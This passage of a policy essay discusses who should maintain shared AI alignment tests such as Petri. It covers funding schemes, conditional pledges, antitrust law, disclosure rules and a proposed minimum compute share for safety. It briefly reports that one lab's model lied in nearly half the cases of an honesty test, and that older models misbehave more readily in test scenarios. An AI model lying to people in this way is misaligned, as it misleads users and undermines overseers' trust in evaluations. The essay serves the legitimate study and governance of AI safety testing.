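| Maintainer | Effect on labs' own effort | Who pays | How it can fail | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab, as Anthropic did with Petri | The lab keeps its own test builders; rivals can lean on them | The lab | It tunes its models to its own test, or loses interest | Its models do better on its own test than on others' |
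| A nonprofit, such as Meridian Labs | Labs may trust the results more, but none has to look after the test | Donors, fees or contracts | It runs short of money, as OpenSSL did | Few new scenarios and slow corrections |
| A government institute, such as AISI | Labs may prepare harder, or treat a pass as official approval | Taxpayers | It loses funding or early access to models | Its results arrive after models come out |
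| A members' body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Members share the cost and can press one another to contribute | Members | Members settle for tests that they all pass | No member ever fails |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry nonprofit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research and a voluntary scheme for sharing information between members, though it has revealed little about how the scheme works. A body like this can reserve some benefits for members who pay, which a maintainer of free software can't do. But xAI, whose model lied in nearly half of the cases in an open honesty test, isn't on the list, so the labs that would gain most from help with testing may not join.

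A nonprofit seems the best choice to keep the held-out scenarios, because a lab that kept them could train on them, and its rivals would always suspect that it had. But a nonprofit has no income from models to fund the work, so it needs a reliable way to get money or scenarios from labs.

### Getting labs to contribute

One way is to give detailed results only to labs that help pay for the test. Suppose the test costs $6 million a year to maintain, and five labs each value detailed results on the held-out scenarios at $4 million. If everyone gets the results for free, each lab can wait for the others to pay. If only contributors get them and the five labs split the cost equally, each pays $1.2 million, and a lab that drops out saves that fee but loses results worth $4 million to it. A sixth lab that values the results at only $0.5 million won't join, so the maintainer should keep a basic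 version free.

To preserve labs' own effort, it is better to ask them for scenarios than for cash. A lab can pay a fee and dismiss its testers, but it needs people who understand alignment to write good scenarios, and it learns from writing them. At present, a lab gets the same library of Petri seeds (test scenarios) whether or not it submits any.

A lab that must contribute scenarios may submit ones its own models already pass. The maintainer can check for this by comparing each lab's results on its own scenarios with its results on everyone else's. It can also accept a new scenario only if at least one model fails it. Anthropic similarly tests draft seeds on a few models, including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet that misbehave more readily.

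Matched funding is another option. A donor who gives the maintainer the full $6 million leaves labs no reason to pay, so the donor could instead offer $3 million to match what labs give. Each dollar from a lab would then buy two dollars of maintenance. The donor has to be willing to leave the test underfunded if labs give nothing, or labs will wait for the donor to cover the shortfall. A lab may also take its contribution out of its alignment team's budget, leaving the team with less for its other work. A drop in the team's headcount in the year of the gift would be a warning sign.

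Labs can also make pledges that bind only if enough others join. In the earlier example, a $60 million test would save each of five labs $30 million. If each lab promises $12 million on condition that all five sign, a lab that refuses gives up a net gain of $18 million, because nobody builds the test. But any one lab can block the deal. If the pledge needs only four labs, at $15 million each, no single lab can block it, but each would like to be the fifth and use the test for free. Sharing held-out results only with labs that sign would reduce that temptation.

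Conditional pledges, which let one lab's effort raise the others', suit an industry in which few companies want to move first. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that every company faces pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder. Some labs' policies are already conditional, but in a way that can let one careless lab lower everyone's effort. Rodriguez notes that in 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar requirements. Anthropic's latest scaling policy drops its earlier promises to slow down or stop unilaterally, as Mowshowitz points out.

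A pledge could cover effort as well as money. For example, four labs could each promise to keep their alignment staff at last year's level as long as the other three do. A single cut, or a false report of one, would release all four, so the labs would need somebody to check the staff numbers. If labs often used this exit clause, it would show that the pledge was failing.

### What antitrust law allows

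Competitors who make such agreements have to consider antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that American courts treat price fixing and similar deals as automatically illegal, but judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, including testing prototypes and exchanging research information. The Act also limits damages to the actual loss rather than three times that amount, but it doesn't cover agreements that restrict output.

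Sharing the cost of a test or exchanging scenarios looks fairly safe. A joint promise to hold back any model that fails is much riskier, because it restricts output. An agreed minimum share of computing power for safety may fall in between, because labs would have less to sell if they took that computing power from their customers.

Uncertainty about antitrust law may discourage even lawful projects. Felstead suggests it may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described some kinds of collaboration as unlikely to cause legal trouble. Labs can still ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan. Felstead would like Congress to exempt some safety work from antitrust law, as it did in 2015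 for sharing information about cyberattacks.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). He is surely right about anything OpenAI does alone, but joint work carries legal risk. A nonprofit can reduce that risk by signing a separate contract with each lab and keeping results for unreleased models confidential. Some risk remains, because a court may infer an agreement between competitors if each signs only on condition that the others do, as in a conditional pledge.

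### What labs have to reveal

A maintainer who offers labs detailed results can ask them to disclose something in return, and a regulator can require it. The simplest condition is that each lab's scores appear under its name, which gives labs more to lose from a bad result. An analyst quoted in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* thinks investors in Anthropic are paying for its credibility on safety, so a poor score might hurt its funding as well as embarrass it.

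Publishing results by lab name also tempts labs to concentrate on what the test measures, as carmakers did when they strengthened the driver's side first. To counter this, the maintainer can require each lab to publish, next to its score, the results of at least one test it built itself. This would make it harder for a lab to drop its own testing unnoticed. Labs should also report both their first and final scores. Otherwise, they can fix an embarrassing fault before anyone hears of it. If the published scores keep improving while results on fresh scenarios don't, the disclosure is rewarding labs for work that only improves their scores on the test.

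Reported safety shares would cover more than a single test does. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, argues for audited reports of the kind Dean and Larsen propose. An auditor would have to check that the jobs it can see match their labels and that the lab has no hidden computing power. Showing the figures only to the auditor may be enough to verify a slowdown, but they would have to be public to pressure labs over their alignment budgets.

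A lab can raise its safety share without doing anything useful, for example by running Petri on every version of a model every night and never reading the transcripts. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also observes that companies' reports about themselves don't replace outside checks.

Outside evaluators who work inside a lab can look beyond such figures. In September 2026 Anthropic promised them ongoing access like an employee's, including a badge, a desk and a company laptop, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's first agreements, signed in November, are narrower. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable.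 They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can say so.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. Frequent redactions and refusals would suggest trouble. Six people working for four months would cost about $1 million at $500,000 a year each, so expense is a weak excuse for a lab to refuse. Evaluators could also see whether a lab had stopped maintaining its own tests, which they couldn't learn from a score or safety share. But four months may be too short to notice a gradual decline.

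### A minimum safety share

A regulator could go further and tell labs how much to spend. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a forum post, proposes that labs commit 25% of their computing power to safety once their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of ability. The share would rise as models became more capable. GPT-6 Astra scores 169 by ptd's figures.

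The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often makes up at least 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. For the trigger, ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, so a model at 205 would be about 150 times as dangerous as Astra. ptd puts the damage from the worst AI attack so far at $3–6 billion, and 150 times that is roughly the $700 billion ptd gives for the Chernobyl disaster. ptd admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified and inaccurate. The nuclear comparison is also loose, because we can't infer from the cost of a reactor's safety equipment how much computing power alignment research can use well. ptd considers 25% far too little for such advanced models and wants it mainly as a precedent for stricter rules.

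*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking the computing power from customers with taking it from capability research. It starts from the same assumed scenario as Gan's model of the race, with 45% of the lab's computing power serving customers.

If a lab takes resources for safety from customers, they get less service but new models arrive on time. Taking the resources from capability research delays new models. This gives safety researchers longer to learn before each dangerous stage, but the lab also spends longer at each stage, and customers wait longer for the finished system. When Gan raises the safety share to about 15%, taking a little more from capability research removes 25% more danger than taking it from customers, but it may leave customers worse off overall.

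Whether it does less harm to take computing power from customers or from capability research depends partly on how much customers can use once the race ends and capability research releases its share. If they can then use more than 63.5% of the total, they lose a lot from delay, so taking the computing from them now does less harm. If they can use less, taking it from capability research does less harm. The starting shares also matter. Gan calculates that if capability research starts with more than 64%, it is the better source even if customers could use everything it released. By Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of the company's spending on computing in 2026 went to something other than paying customers. This suggests capability research is the better source, though some of that spending may have gone elsewhere.

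If customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received during the race, and the lab does more of its safety work early, when it helps at every later stage, the risk falls from 75% to 51%. These figures are for one lab that obeys an enforceable rule, and they depend on safety research being fairly productive. If it were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would add more danger than it removed.

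The next table applies Gan's formulas to a minimum of 25% of the lab's total computing power. In the last row, half of the supposed increase in safety work is relabeled capability research.

| Allocation | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Months to finish | Speed of safety learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 5% | 45% | 18 | 1 |
| 25% minimum, customers pay | 50% | 25% | 25% | 18 | 1.62 |
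| 25% minimum, capability research pays | 30% | 25% | 45% | 21 | 1.62 |
| The same, with half the increase relabelled | 40% | 15% | 45% | 19.3 | 1.37 |

Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing, since labs also learn from watching their models in use, and that the other half has diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, five times the computing power makes safety learning only 1.62 times as fast. If all the extra computing were taken from customers, they would lose about a quarter of their service during the race.

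The last row shows why relabelling is the main objection to a minimum share. The lab reports the same 25% as in the row above, but the delay shrinks from 3 months to 1.3 and the gain in learning falls from 62% to 37%. The lab can do this without lying, because much work serves both purposes and a manager with a target to meet will tend to call it safety. Gan expects this overlap to make a fixed rule harder to choose in advance, because it changes the rule's downsides.

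Dean and Larsen's broad definition of capability work closes the most obvious loophole but also discourages safety research with useful side effects. They would have each lab describe perhaps 30 of the projects it doesn't count as capability work, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they use. If 5% of that computing were mislabelled, the sample would have about a 79% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. But if readers could recognise only a quarter of such projects from the description, the chance of catching one would fall to about 31%. Dean and Larsen also warn that a lab could move capability work to computers that the report doesn't cover.

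A rule that labs can easily evade puts honest labs at a disadvantage. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to avoid rules that systematically disadvantage cautious labs. They would start with transparency and push companies to move resources only if automated AI research passes a threshold of severe risk.

If one open test saves a large lab about 1% of its alignment budget, a 25% minimum is also far more than is needed to counter crowding out alone. It has to be justified by the danger of advanced AI. Someone who only wants to stop a test from displacing labs' own work can ask for much less. Any lab that receives detailed results could report how many hours its staff spent that year writing scenarios, reading transcripts and repairing faults, and let an outside evaluator check a sample. Labs could exaggerate these hours too, but an evaluator can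 ask the staff what they did.
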